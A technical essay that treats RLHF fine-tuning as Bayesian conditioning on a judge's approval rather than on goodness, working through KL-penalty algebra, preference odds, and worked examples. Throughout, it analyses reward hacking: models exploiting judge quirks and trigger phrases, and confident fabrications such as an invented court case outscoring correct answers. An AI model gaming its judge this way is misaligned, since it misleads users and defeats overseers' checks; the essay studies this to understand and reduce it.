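# Conditioning a language model on a judge's approval rather than on being good

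## Fine-tuning a language model as updating a prior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes what a language model tends to write. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which of the two they will prefer, and further training moves the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. The classic form of RLHF also penalizes the language model for drifting away from where it started. With this penalty, the training corresponds exactly to Bayesian updating. The original model is the prior, the scores supply the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior, the distribution that prior and evidence jointly imply. It is less clear whether the scores are evidence that an output is good or only that somebody or something judged it good, and the two differ whenever a judge makes mistakes.

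### From text to scores

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, based on the text so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or fragments. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the first and longest stage of training, which adjusts the model to make a vast body of existing text as probable as possible. The resulting base model defines a distribution π0(y|x) over outputs y for a prompt x. Because it imitates the text it was trained on, it also reproduces the insults and falsehoods in that text.

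To steer the model towards something better, developers need a number that measures "better". People find it hard to grade a text on an absolute scale and fairly easy to say which of two texts they prefer, so the usual data are pairwise choices. The Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. It gives each output y a score r(y) and sets the probability that a person prefers output a to output b at

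P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If the two outputs have equal scores, each wins half the time. If a leads by 1 point, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, about 88%. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an output and returns the score r(y). Developers fit it by making the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, gives the variant used for Meta's Llama 2, which uses a wider target gap in score where annotators expressed a stronger preference. The basic formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

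The people who label the data often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two earlier projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. Annotators agreed with the researchers running the study 77% of the time in one project and 63% in another. A reward model therefore summarizes how a particular group of people tended to choose. A judge is anything that scores outputs during training or selection, such as a reward model, a person, or a second language model used as a grader.

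### The optimum is a posterior

If training only maximized the average score, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or share it among the outputs tied for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. A post Korbak published on the same argument gives a small example. A model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text, and it ended up repeating "Paris" as often as it could, although one mention already earned the full reward. Even a flawless reward would not prevent the collapse, because any probability on a lower-scoring output reduces the average score.

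The standard remedy is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the penalty is heavy where the new model puts a lot of probability on outputs that the original model considered unlikely. Training then maximizes

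F(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(y) − β KL(π‖π0)

where β sets the price of moving away, so that a smaller β means harder optimization. A few lines of algebra find the best π. Put both terms under one sum and take out a factor of −β:

F(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π0(y|x) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression in the inner denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it:

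π∗(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of this new distribution the objective becomes

F(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π∗)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π∗, so π∗ is the only distribution that maximizes F. It is the exponential tilt of the base model, obtained by multiplying each output's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling.

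Bayes' rule has the same form. For a piece of evidence e it reads

P(y|e,x) = P(y|x) P(e|y,x) / P(e|x)

The base model π0(y|x) corresponds to the prior P(y|x), and the factor exp(r(y)/β) corresponds to the likelihood P(e|y,x), the probability of the evidence if the output is y. Z(x), the average of that factor over the base model's outputs, corresponds to P(e|x). A probability cannot exceed 1, but exp(r(y)/β) can. If the scores have an upper bound, subtracting it from every score fixes this without changing the updated distribution, because the resulting constant factor cancels when dividing by Z(x).

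An invented example with three outputs shows the effect of β. A prompt asks whether a clause in a contract is enforceable. Output A is correct and hedged. Output B is confident but wrong, and it cites a court case that does not exist. Output C is off topic. The judge cannot look up the case and rates B highest.

| | Score | Base model | Tilt at β = 1 | Tilt at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, hedged | 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
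| B: wrong, confident | 2 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| C: off the topic | 0 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Average score | | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.90 |

At β = 1 the three factors are about 2.72, 7.39 and 1. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 1.63, 0.74 and 0.30, and dividing these by their total of 2.67 gives the column in the table. At β = 0.25 every factor is raised to the fourth power, as if the same piece of evidence were counted four times. B's factor is then almost 3,000, which outweighs its low starting probability.

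The average score rises from each column to the next. The probability of a correct answer rises from 0.60 to 0.61, because the mild update mostly takes probability from C, and then falls to 0.10. This is a small example of overoptimization, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the term more broadly, as a mismatch between a training metric and the final evaluations of interest. Researchers have measured the pattern in real models.

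### Choosing the target and reaching it

The main claim of Korbak and colleagues follows from the last form of F. Maximizing F is the same as minimizing the divergence between the trained model and π∗, which makes it a case of variational inference. Statisticians routinely use this method when a posterior is too hard to compute, searching a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to it. Here the family is every distribution the network can represent. On this view, the KL penalty turns a search for one best output into an update of a whole distribution, which explains why models trained this way stay fluent and varied.

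They also point out that maximizing reward without the penalty makes the model degenerate, whereas a related method that minimizes a slightly different divergence, and is not reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF's. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. The comparison concerns fluency and diversity, and gives no reason to think that the target is a good one.

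A second idea in the paper, the separation of modelling from inference, is more useful for that question. Modelling means choosing the target distribution. One choice is to exponentiate a score. Another, for a developer who wants a chatbot never to swear, is to multiply the base model's probabilities by 0 for every text with a swear word and by 1 for the rest. Inference means getting samples from the chosen target. One way is to train the weights. Another is to leave the base model unchanged, discard its unacceptable outputs and draw again.

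Best-of-n sampling, a common method related to filtering, draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. In the contract example, best-of-4 returns the wrong answer B about 34% of the time and best-of-20 about 88% of the time. Increasing n shifts the results towards the same output, even though no weights have changed.

The two steps can fail separately. A developer may choose the wrong target distribution, or choose the right one but train a model that doesn't match it. Better algorithms and more computing power fix only the second problem. If the target is wrong, they make the result worse by bringing the model closer to it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, writing that a reward model is always a proxy for the underlying preferences and that a language model trained against it can exploit its errors. But their analysis takes the reward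 model as given.

### Is the penalty a principle or a convenience?

People who had worked on the method objected to the post. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, agreed that separating modelling from inference was valuable, but denied that a spread-out distribution is usually desirable. He argued that the best action is not random, so a model should often converge on the single output that looks best given what it knows. If a user needs ten different attempts at a problem, developers can reward that directly, for instance by scoring each attempt on whether it works given that the earlier ones failed. Staying close to web text looked like a hack to Christiano, useful because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Jacob Hilton similarly argued that, at the modest amounts of optimization then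 in use, any sensible way of limiting how fast the model changes would probably work, even without the explicit penalty.

Korbak replied to Hilton that such methods implicitly impose a KL penalty, so they still amount to updating a prior. Korbak also suggested to Christiano that web text may already roughly match human preferences and need only a small correction. A reward model would then have to be reliable only on text resembling web text, which is far easier than being reliable everywhere. A perfect reward model may be out of reach, and a good Bayesian should not blindly trust an imperfect one. Another participant argued that anyone who doubts people will ever give good feedback on a task as complex as telling the truth has a strong reason to stay near existing data, because this protects against optimizing bad feedback.

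Christiano's objection is persuasive when the reward is correct, because there is then little reason to deliberately return the second-best answer. The replies concern a reward that is partly wrong. In that case the prior gives some protection, but how much depends on how rare the misjudged outputs were under the base model and how hard the developer optimizes. In the contract example, the base model's low probability for B was enough protection at β = 1 but not at β = 0.25.

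Lambert reports that in 2026 developers are dropping the penalty from recipes for training agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and those of Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own group set β to zero after finding that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward. In many of these recipes the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Training is exactly equivalent to updating a prior only when the penalty is present and training reaches its optimum; otherwise the equivalence is at best approximate.

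### What has the model been conditioned on?

Even with the penalty, a theorem about the optimum does not establish what kind of system training actually produces. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a base model as a predictor of text and ask whether it remains one after RLHF. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that the trained model behaves like the original predictor conditioned on some observation, as if someone had told it a fact about the text to come. They worry that training might instead produce an agent that pursues high reward. The base model must already contain mechanisms for predicting people who pursue goals, and further training might make those mechanisms control the output directly. They consider the conditioning hypothesis plausible but uncertain. KL penalties support it, but trained models often settle on one rewarded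 way of answering and neglect others that are equally good, which an exact posterior would not do.

From here on, we assume that the hypothesis is true and that training has reached its target. Any remaining flaws in the outputs then come from the target.

Let G, for goodness, be the event that an output is what people actually want from it, whether or not the judge approves. Let J, the verdict, be the event that the judge approves the output, for example by preferring it to a reference answer. In the contract example, conditioning the base model on G would leave only A, while conditioning it on J would keep B and make it more likely than before. This is because B is a persuasive bad output, meaning one that is not good but that the judge reliably approves. The term does not imply an intent to deceive, since the base model generated B before any judge had seen it. Hubinger and colleagues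 make a similar distinction when they point out that one can condition a predictor on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there.

Fine-tuning tilts the language model by multiplying each output's probability by exp(r(y)/β). In Bayes' rule, that factor acts as the probability of some event given the output. The event could be G, that the output is good, or J, that the judge approves of it.

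## Which event the reward's likelihood describes

The factor exp(r(y)/β) is a positive number computed from a score. It is not literally the probability that the judge approves of the output or that the output is good, and the derivation of the tilt does not require it to be a probability. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore calls it a pseudo-likelihood and calls the operation a generalized Bayes update. To say what fine-tuning conditions on, we must name an event whose probability is proportional to this factor. Several events qualify, but all of them concern the score or the judge, not whether the output is good.

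### The optimality variable

The question is older than the fine-tuning of language models. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews a framework called control as inference, which turns the choice of actions, for instance by a robot, into a problem of probabilistic inference. A probabilistic model of states and actions contains no rewards, so Levine adds a yes-or-no variable O to every time step. O = 1 means that the step is "optimal", and its probability is, by stipulation,

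P(O = 1 | state, action) = exp(r(state, action))

Levine grants that this may look "peculiar and arbitrary". The reason to use it is that, if every action leads to a predictable next state, conditioning on O = 1 at all steps weights each course of action by the exponential of its total reward. Some versions divide the reward by a temperature, which serves as β. Writing one answer to one prompt is the single-step case, and Korbak and colleagues interpret it the same way, taking as evidence the assumption that the language model is optimal in terms of r.

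The definition requires rewards to have an upper bound, which Levine subtracts from them so that no probability exceeds 1. One can instead drop O and treat exp(r) as a weight rather than a probability. Levine shows that this leads to the same inferences and calls the choice a notational convenience. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) avoids the problem by using a logistic function of the reward, whose value always lies between 0 and 1.

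In the contract example, the highest score is 2. Subtracting it from each score and exponentiating at β = 1 gives answer B a probability of 1 of being "optimal", A a probability of 0.37 and C a probability of 0.14. We can make this a real event by drawing an answer from the base model, tossing a coin that lands heads with that answer's probability, and keeping the answer only on heads. The answers we keep follow the tilted distribution exactly. The coin's bias depends only on the score, so someone who learns that it landed heads learns nothing about the invented court case that the score did not already reflect.

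The word "optimal" suggests more than this. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) compares the framework's posterior with the probability that an action is the best one. In its example, an agent has N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N each give slightly less. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. Action 2 therefore has a 50% chance of being the best, and actions 3 to N have no chance. But the expected reward of action 2 is 0, so exponentiating expected rewards gives it a weight of 1, against about 2.7 for each of the others. With 100 actions, action 2 receives about 0.4% of the probability, and the 98 actions that cannot be the best receive almost 99%.

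*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) likewise treats exponentiated reward as an approximation to the event of being optimal, and finds that the resulting posteriors can be arbitrarily poor. Both papers are about agents that must explore to discover which actions are rewarded, which is a different problem from a judge's mistakes. Their point about the optimality variable still applies to language models. The framework defines "optimal" only by the formula exp(r), so conditioning on it cannot add information about goodness that r lacks.

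### Odds instead of a probability

When people's choices between pairs of outputs produced the scores, a more informative reading is available. Fix a reference answer for the prompt and let p(y) be the probability that the judge prefers y to it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, dividing p(y) by 1 − p(y) gives

exp(r(y) − r(ref)) = p(y) / (1 − p(y))

The right-hand side is the odds that the judge prefers y to the reference. Subtracting r(ref) from every score leaves the tilt unchanged, so at β = 1 ordinary fine-tuning multiplies each output's original probability by these odds. Conditioning on this preference, the event J, would instead multiply it by the preference's probability, p(y). The odds and p(y) are nearly equal when p(y) is small, but the odds grow without limit as p(y) approaches 1.

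*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves the same relation for any two outputs. If a share α of raters prefers the first output to the second, ideal training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by (α/(1 − α)) raised to the power 1/β. Actual training can fall well short of this ideal. The paper measures how often a model gives the preferred output of a pair the higher probability. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, the formula implied about 98% after adjusting for length (the median over a range of β), but the actual rate was 54%.

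Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that, under Bradley–Terry, RLHF maximizes the average log-odds of preference minus the KL penalty. Raising an output's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds about as much to this objective as raising it from 50% to 91%. If one output always beats another, the odds are infinite, and the optimum gives the loser zero probability however large β is. Small samples can also produce infinite odds by chance. When 80% of people prefer an output, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a score fitted exactly to their choices would be infinite.

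Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that RLHF often avoids infinite scores in practice because developers limit how closely the reward model fits the data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, lacks this accidental protection. In the Bayesian reading, the strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on how closely developers fit the judge's preferences.

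### Exact conditioning on a verdict

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the event and work back to the reward. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is "good" and want the trained model to sample from the base model conditioned on a yes. By Bayes' rule this target is proportional to

π0(y|x) P(good | x, y)

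Training a language model π0 to maximize a reward u(y), with a KL penalty at β = 1, produces a policy proportional to π0(y|x) exp(u(y)). This is the same as conditioning π0 on the response being good if u(y) is log P(good | x, y).

It remains to get that probability from the scores. If annotators had labelled single outputs as good or bad, a model trained on the labels would estimate it directly. Pairwise data fix only the differences between scores, so Wang and colleagues count an output as good if the judge would prefer it to a reference output. Writing σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) for the logistic function, the probability of this is σ(r(y) − r(ref)), so the quantity to maximize is

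u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r(ref))

u rises one for one with the score when the score is far below the reference's, and levels off just below zero when it is far above. Suppose the judge prefers one output to the reference with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.99. Using raw scores multiplies the relative weight of the better output by 999/99, or about 10, while using transformed scores multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference between these outputs, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish them.

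The formula also shows when the ordinary tilt amounts to conditioning on a preference. If the reference answer scores far above anything the base model writes, every p(y) is tiny and nearly equal to the corresponding odds, so the transformation only subtracts a constant from the score. Fine-tuning on raw scores at β = 1 is therefore the limiting case of conditioning on beating an almost unbeatable answer. The outputs most likely to beat that answer include any that the judge badly overrates.

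The sum of two transformed scores also has a meaning, since it is the logarithm of the product of two probabilities. If the verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given output, this product is the probability that the output passes both. Wang and colleagues compare an output that wins 90% of the time on each property with one that wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The two outputs have the same total raw score, but adding transformed scores favours the balanced output, whose product of probabilities is about 1.8 times as high.

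Their experiment used public data from Anthropic, about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Half of each set trained a reward model with 220 million parameters, and the other half supplied prompts for fine-tuning a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They repeated the fine-tuning at several strengths of the KL penalty, with both raw and transformed scores. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile among the starting model's own answers to the prompt.

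Two other models judged the results: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and a larger PaLM 2 model prompted to compare pairs of answers. By both measures, the transformed scores gave better results at every distance from the starting model. Answers were also less often formatted as lists and less often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, two habits that had earned high scores. The reference was essential, since applying the logistic function with a reference value of zero for every prompt made results worse. Centering the scores on the reference without the logistic function made no difference, as the theory predicts.

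This is good evidence, for models of that generation, that exact conditioning reduces the exploitation of a reward model's quirks. It cannot show much about the annotators' mistakes, because the larger reward model learned from the same comparisons and would tend to approve of whatever had fooled the annotators, and the PaLM 2 evaluator was another automated judge.

Calling the event "good" obscures this limit. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues define "good" as having a score above a reference value. In their theorem, it means winning a comparison with a reference output, where the fitted model gives the probability of winning. Both definitions describe a verdict J, which the invented court case in the contract example does not prevent.

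### Repeated verdicts

Wang and colleagues allow the target to be π0(y|x) p(y)^(1/β), to control how strongly training favours approved outputs. If 1/β is a whole number k, the factor p(y)^k is the probability that k independent judgments all favour y over the reference, so a smaller β corresponds to more verdicts. Setting β to 0.25 conditions on unanimous approval by a panel of four. For raw scores, the factor at the same β is the odds raised to the fourth power, which is the probability that all four prefer y divided by the probability that all four prefer the reference.

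The contract example shows how much this matters. Let the reference answer have a score of 1, the same as A.

| | Base model | Raw scores, β = 1 | One verdict | Raw scores, β = 0.25 | Four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, hedged | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| B: wrong, confident | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| C: off the topic | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

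Conditioning on verdicts changes the probabilities less than the tilt does at the same β, but it favours the same wrong answer, B. The transformation limits the effect of each verdict but not the number of verdicts. One verdict raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.16, four raise it to 0.42, and twenty raise it above 0.99.

Usually no one collects these verdicts. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability over a random choice of whom to ask, so k independent judgments would mean asking k people separately. In training, the reward model scores the output once, and the exponent stands in for the other k − 1 approvals. Even a real panel's judgments would be independent only in a narrow sense. Its members' choices would vary at random around p(y), but if none of them could look up the case, they would all lean towards B for the same reason.

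### A threshold and a tilt

Conditioning on a score above some threshold differs from applying an exponential tilt. In the comments on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), LawrenceC imagines a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one faulty sentence to which the judge mistakenly gives 100,000. About 10,000 ordinary sentences score above 99, so conditioning on a score above 99 returns the faulty sentence about once in 10,000 draws. An exponential tilt can make the model produce only that sentence, and LawrenceC thinks it is very tricky, perhaps impossible, to find a KL penalty that improves the score without this happening.

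No value of β both selects good ordinary sentences and avoids the faulty one. Suppose the base model gives every sentence the same probability. The faulty sentence then gets more than half of the total probability unless β is above roughly 7,200. At that value, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, and the average score of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to about 50.1. Making the faulty sentence as rare as it is under the threshold takes a β of almost 22,000, which leaves the relative probabilities of the ordinary sentences almost unchanged.

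Tilting and conditioning differ because they satisfy different constraints. The tilt is the distribution closest to the base model in KL divergence among all those with a given average score. Conditioning the base model on scoring above a threshold gives the closest distribution among all those whose every output scores above that threshold. A single enormous score can raise an average by itself, but it counts the same as any other score above a threshold.

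*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related example in which outliers reverse the effect of training. Every output in one group scores 1. In the other group, nearly all score 0 and a few have a high score R. If R is 10 and 1% of the second group receives it, that group's average is only 0.1. At β = 10 the tilt still favours the first group, by about 9%. At β = 1 it favours the second by a factor of about 80, almost entirely because of the rare high scores.

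The log-sigmoid transformation behaves like a threshold with a soft edge. In LawrenceC's example, with a reference score of 99, conditioning on one favorable verdict returns the faulty sentence about once in 13,000 draws, and conditioning on twenty returns it about a quarter of the time. This is because the faulty sentence is certain to win every comparison, while the best ordinary sentences win only 73% of theirs. A sharp threshold becomes dangerous when it is set too high, since only about 100 ordinary sentences score above 99.99 and only the faulty one scores above 100.

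In the same discussion, Buck argues that there is no general answer to whether the tilt or selection by score does more damage at a given level of reward, because it depends on how the judge's scores and true quality vary together. That seems right. In LawrenceC's case, the judge makes only one error, a gross one. If its errors were common and moderate, like overrating answer B, the overrated answers would easily pass a threshold.

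### From goodness to the score

Every event considered so far is defined in terms of the score. Goodness influences the score only indirectly. A person's judgment is used as a substitute for goodness, a model is fitted to predict that judgment, and training uses the model's prediction as the score.

A person may be unable to tell whether an output is good. Buck distinguishes overseers who don't know, whose feedback fails to select for good outputs, from overseers who are wrong, whose feedback selects for outputs that deceive them. The commenter davidad gives an example of the second kind, in which people approve of an impressive-looking fabrication more readily than of "I don't know". Another commenter, Erik Jenner, suggests that raters might prefer simple answers because they feel more confident evaluating them, even if the simplest convincing answer tends to be false. In the contract example,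 the failure occurs at this point, before any model has learned anything. It also matters whose judgment developers collect. Korbak and colleagues note that most RLHF studies had recruited their crowdworkers only in the United States, or in the United States and Southeast Asia.

Fitting a reward model to these judgments loses more information. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify two approximations. The first replaces comparisons between outputs with a single score for each output. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. The second assumes that the reward model remains accurate on outputs unlike those in its training data, and further training may lead the language model to write such outputs. According to Chen and colleagues, most preference datasets also use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice, so a narrow majority and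 a unanimous one can look alike.

A Bradley–Terry score has no meaning on its own, so a 3 on one prompt and a 3 on another may represent quite different chances of beating a decent answer. Exponentiating the raw score gives odds rather than a probability, and β adds an exponent that does not correspond to any count of actual judgments. Wang and colleagues' method corrects much of what goes wrong in using the fitted model's score, but it takes the model's predictions as given, so it cannot restore anything lost in earlier steps.

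*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that RLHF shifts a model towards more acceptable outputs, in the sense that the chance of exceeding any given level of acceptability is at least as high after RLHF as before. The proof explicitly assumes that the reward equals acceptability for every prompt and output. Without this assumption, the same argument guarantees only a shift towards outputs with higher reward.

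## How a favourable verdict changes the odds that an output is good

A judge that makes mistakes can still provide evidence. If it approves good outputs more often than bad ones, an output it has approved is more likely to be good than one drawn at random. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change most simply in odds:

P(good | J) / P(bad | J) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(J | good) / P(J | bad)]

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which the judge approves good outputs divided by the rate at which it approves bad ones. If the ratio is 1, approval leaves the odds unchanged, and if it is below 1, approval makes the output less likely to be good. The ratio depends on which bad outputs the judge sees. Conditioning on approval removes the bad outputs that the judge catches and keeps the ones it misses, so a second favourable verdict raises the odds less than the first, and later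 ones can lower them.

### An example with persuasive outputs

Suppose 20% of a base model's outputs for some prompt are good, and the judge approves each with probability 0.80. Another 79% are plain bad outputs, which the judge approves with probability 0.10. The remaining 1% are persuasive bad outputs, which the judge approves with probability 0.99.

The average approval rate for bad outputs is (0.79 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.80, or about 0.111. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.111, or about 7.2. One approval therefore raises the odds of a good output from 0.25 to 1.8, a probability of 0.64.

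Conditioning on k favourable verdicts multiplies each group's share by its approval probability k times, as an exponent of k does. Before rescaling, the three shares are

good: 0.20 × 0.80^k

plain bad: 0.79 × 0.10^k

persuasive bad: 0.01 × 0.99^k

| Favourable verdicts | Good | Plain bad | Persuasive bad | Chance that the next verdict is favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
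| 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The approval rate rises all the way down the table, but the share of good outputs peaks at three verdicts and then falls, because later verdicts have likelihood ratios below 1. The ratio is 7.2 for the first verdict, 4.0 for the second and 1.35 for the third. After three verdicts, persuasive outputs make up 92% of the remaining bad outputs, so the judge approves bad outputs more often than good ones. The ratio drops to 0.87 for the fourth verdict and approaches 0.80/0.99, or 0.81, for later ones. The judge is the same throughout, but the share of bad outputs it rejects falls from 89% at the first verdict to 8% at the fourth.

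This is overoptimization, and every step of it is correct inference. An output that this judge has approved twenty times has only a 22% chance of being good, and a more accurate training algorithm would reproduce that 22% more closely. The problem is that the likelihood describes the judge's approval, when the developer wanted good outputs.

The same pattern appears in other fields. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a laboratory test that tells whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy and errs 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, the potters added the trace element that the test detects, so the test is positive 90% of the time wherever the pot was made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row. After twenty it has fallen to about 62%, and it approaches 50% with more, because so many positives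 in a row suggest that the pot is one of those with the added element. They also find that ten unanimous identifications in a police line-up are weaker evidence of guilt than three, even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect.

An investigator can treat a perfect record as a warning. Fine-tuning instead makes the language model produce whatever would earn one.

### Random and systematic errors

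The damage in the example comes from how the judge's errors cluster. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a judging error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on another feature of the prompt or output, such as a keyword or a particular format.

A second judge could have the same average error rates as the one above but make only random errors. It would approve 80% of good outputs and 11.1% of bad outputs of every kind. After one favourable verdict, an output is again 64% likely to be good. Each later favourable verdict has the same likelihood ratio of 7.2, so the share of good outputs reaches 99% after three verdicts and is practically 100% after ten. Measuring average error rates on the base model's outputs would not distinguish the two judges.

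A language model cannot exploit a judge's random errors, because no feature of its outputs makes them more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Rate or Fate?*, for training in which an unreliable checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. They find that the direction of learning depends only on Youden's index, the approval rate for good outputs minus the approval rate for bad ones. If the index is positive, bad outputs die out, and more noise only slows this. If it is negative, bad outputs take over. When they trained a small Qwen model on programming tasks with artificial noise, accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

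In the Bayesian picture, the index determines how strong the evidence is at a given β. When the reward is a fresh verdict each time, an output's average reward is its approval probability, so the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of a good output by exp(index/β). A judge with an index of 0.5 therefore gives the same result as a perfect judge with β twice as large. Random error weakens the evidence without changing its direction, but at a fixed β the trained model ends up worse than with a perfect judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, similarly reports that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when there is a KL penalty or a limited training budget.

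Models vary a good deal in how much random error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions had been flipped, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In the same experiment, a Llama model collapsed when just 30% were flipped, although an index of 0.4 predicts only slow learning.

Systematic errors can do much more harm. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on arithmetic problems, using a checker that was always right except for one kind of error they had built in. Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but left final performance much the same. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid the format and then caught up. But the models often exploited wrong approvals, and the effect depended on what triggered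 the approval. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero as the model began to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result.

These triggers were artificial, but models also find natural ones. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model used as a judge tended to approve answers that began with a typical opening for reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:".

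A judge's errors can also depend on the task without being exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs pass. Nearly half of the reward for programs that only the weak tests accepted went to programs with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated on certain tasks, so the errors were far from random. But the share of faulty programs that passed did not grow in any of the three model families, presumably because the models had no general habit to learn that would trigger the errors.

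Reward models complicate the distinction because they normally give the same text the same score every time. Even an error that follows no pattern across texts is therefore fixed for each text. A model trained by gradient descent can learn little from such errors, but best-of-n can still select texts that scored well by luck. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Whether selecting such texts lowers quality depends on how the errors are distributed at very high scores.

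### How long the prior protects

At the start of the example, good outputs are twenty times as common as persuasive ones. Each favourable verdict multiplies the ratio of persuasive to good outputs by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so the two groups become equally common after 14 verdicts. After 21 verdicts, good outputs are rarer than under the base model.

If persuasive outputs were ten times rarer, at one in 1,000, this point of equality would come after 25 verdicts. At one in a million, it would come after 57. Each tenfold reduction delays this point by about eleven verdicts, so a base model that almost never writes persuasive bad outputs protects well against mild optimization but offers little protection against strong optimization.

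The prior protects much less when the base model often writes bad but persuasive outputs. If in the example these made up 20% of its outputs and plain bad ones 60%, the share of good outputs would peak at only 39%, after two favourable verdicts. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that even a small change to a model can concentrate probability on an exploit close to its original behaviour.

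Egashira and colleagues saw a related pattern when they repeated their experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Among phrases that went with wrong answers, those that were common at the start led to collapse, while those that were rare usually became rarer and did no harm.

This second finding is consistent with the arithmetic above, because persuasive outputs that start out rare eventually outnumber good ones only if the judge is more likely to approve them. The judge in the example approves persuasive outputs with probability 0.99 and good ones with probability 0.80, whereas the checker in the experiment approved every correct answer. If the judge approved good outputs with probability 0.99 too, they would stay twenty times as common as persuasive ones, and the share of good outputs would rise to 95% and remain there.

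For the same reason, the way developers combine verdicts matters. An exponent corresponds to requiring unanimous approval, which good outputs often fail to get when each verdict has a 20% chance of being unfavourable. If a large panel decided by majority, nearly all good outputs and nearly all persuasive ones would pass, and the share of good outputs would again be about 95%.

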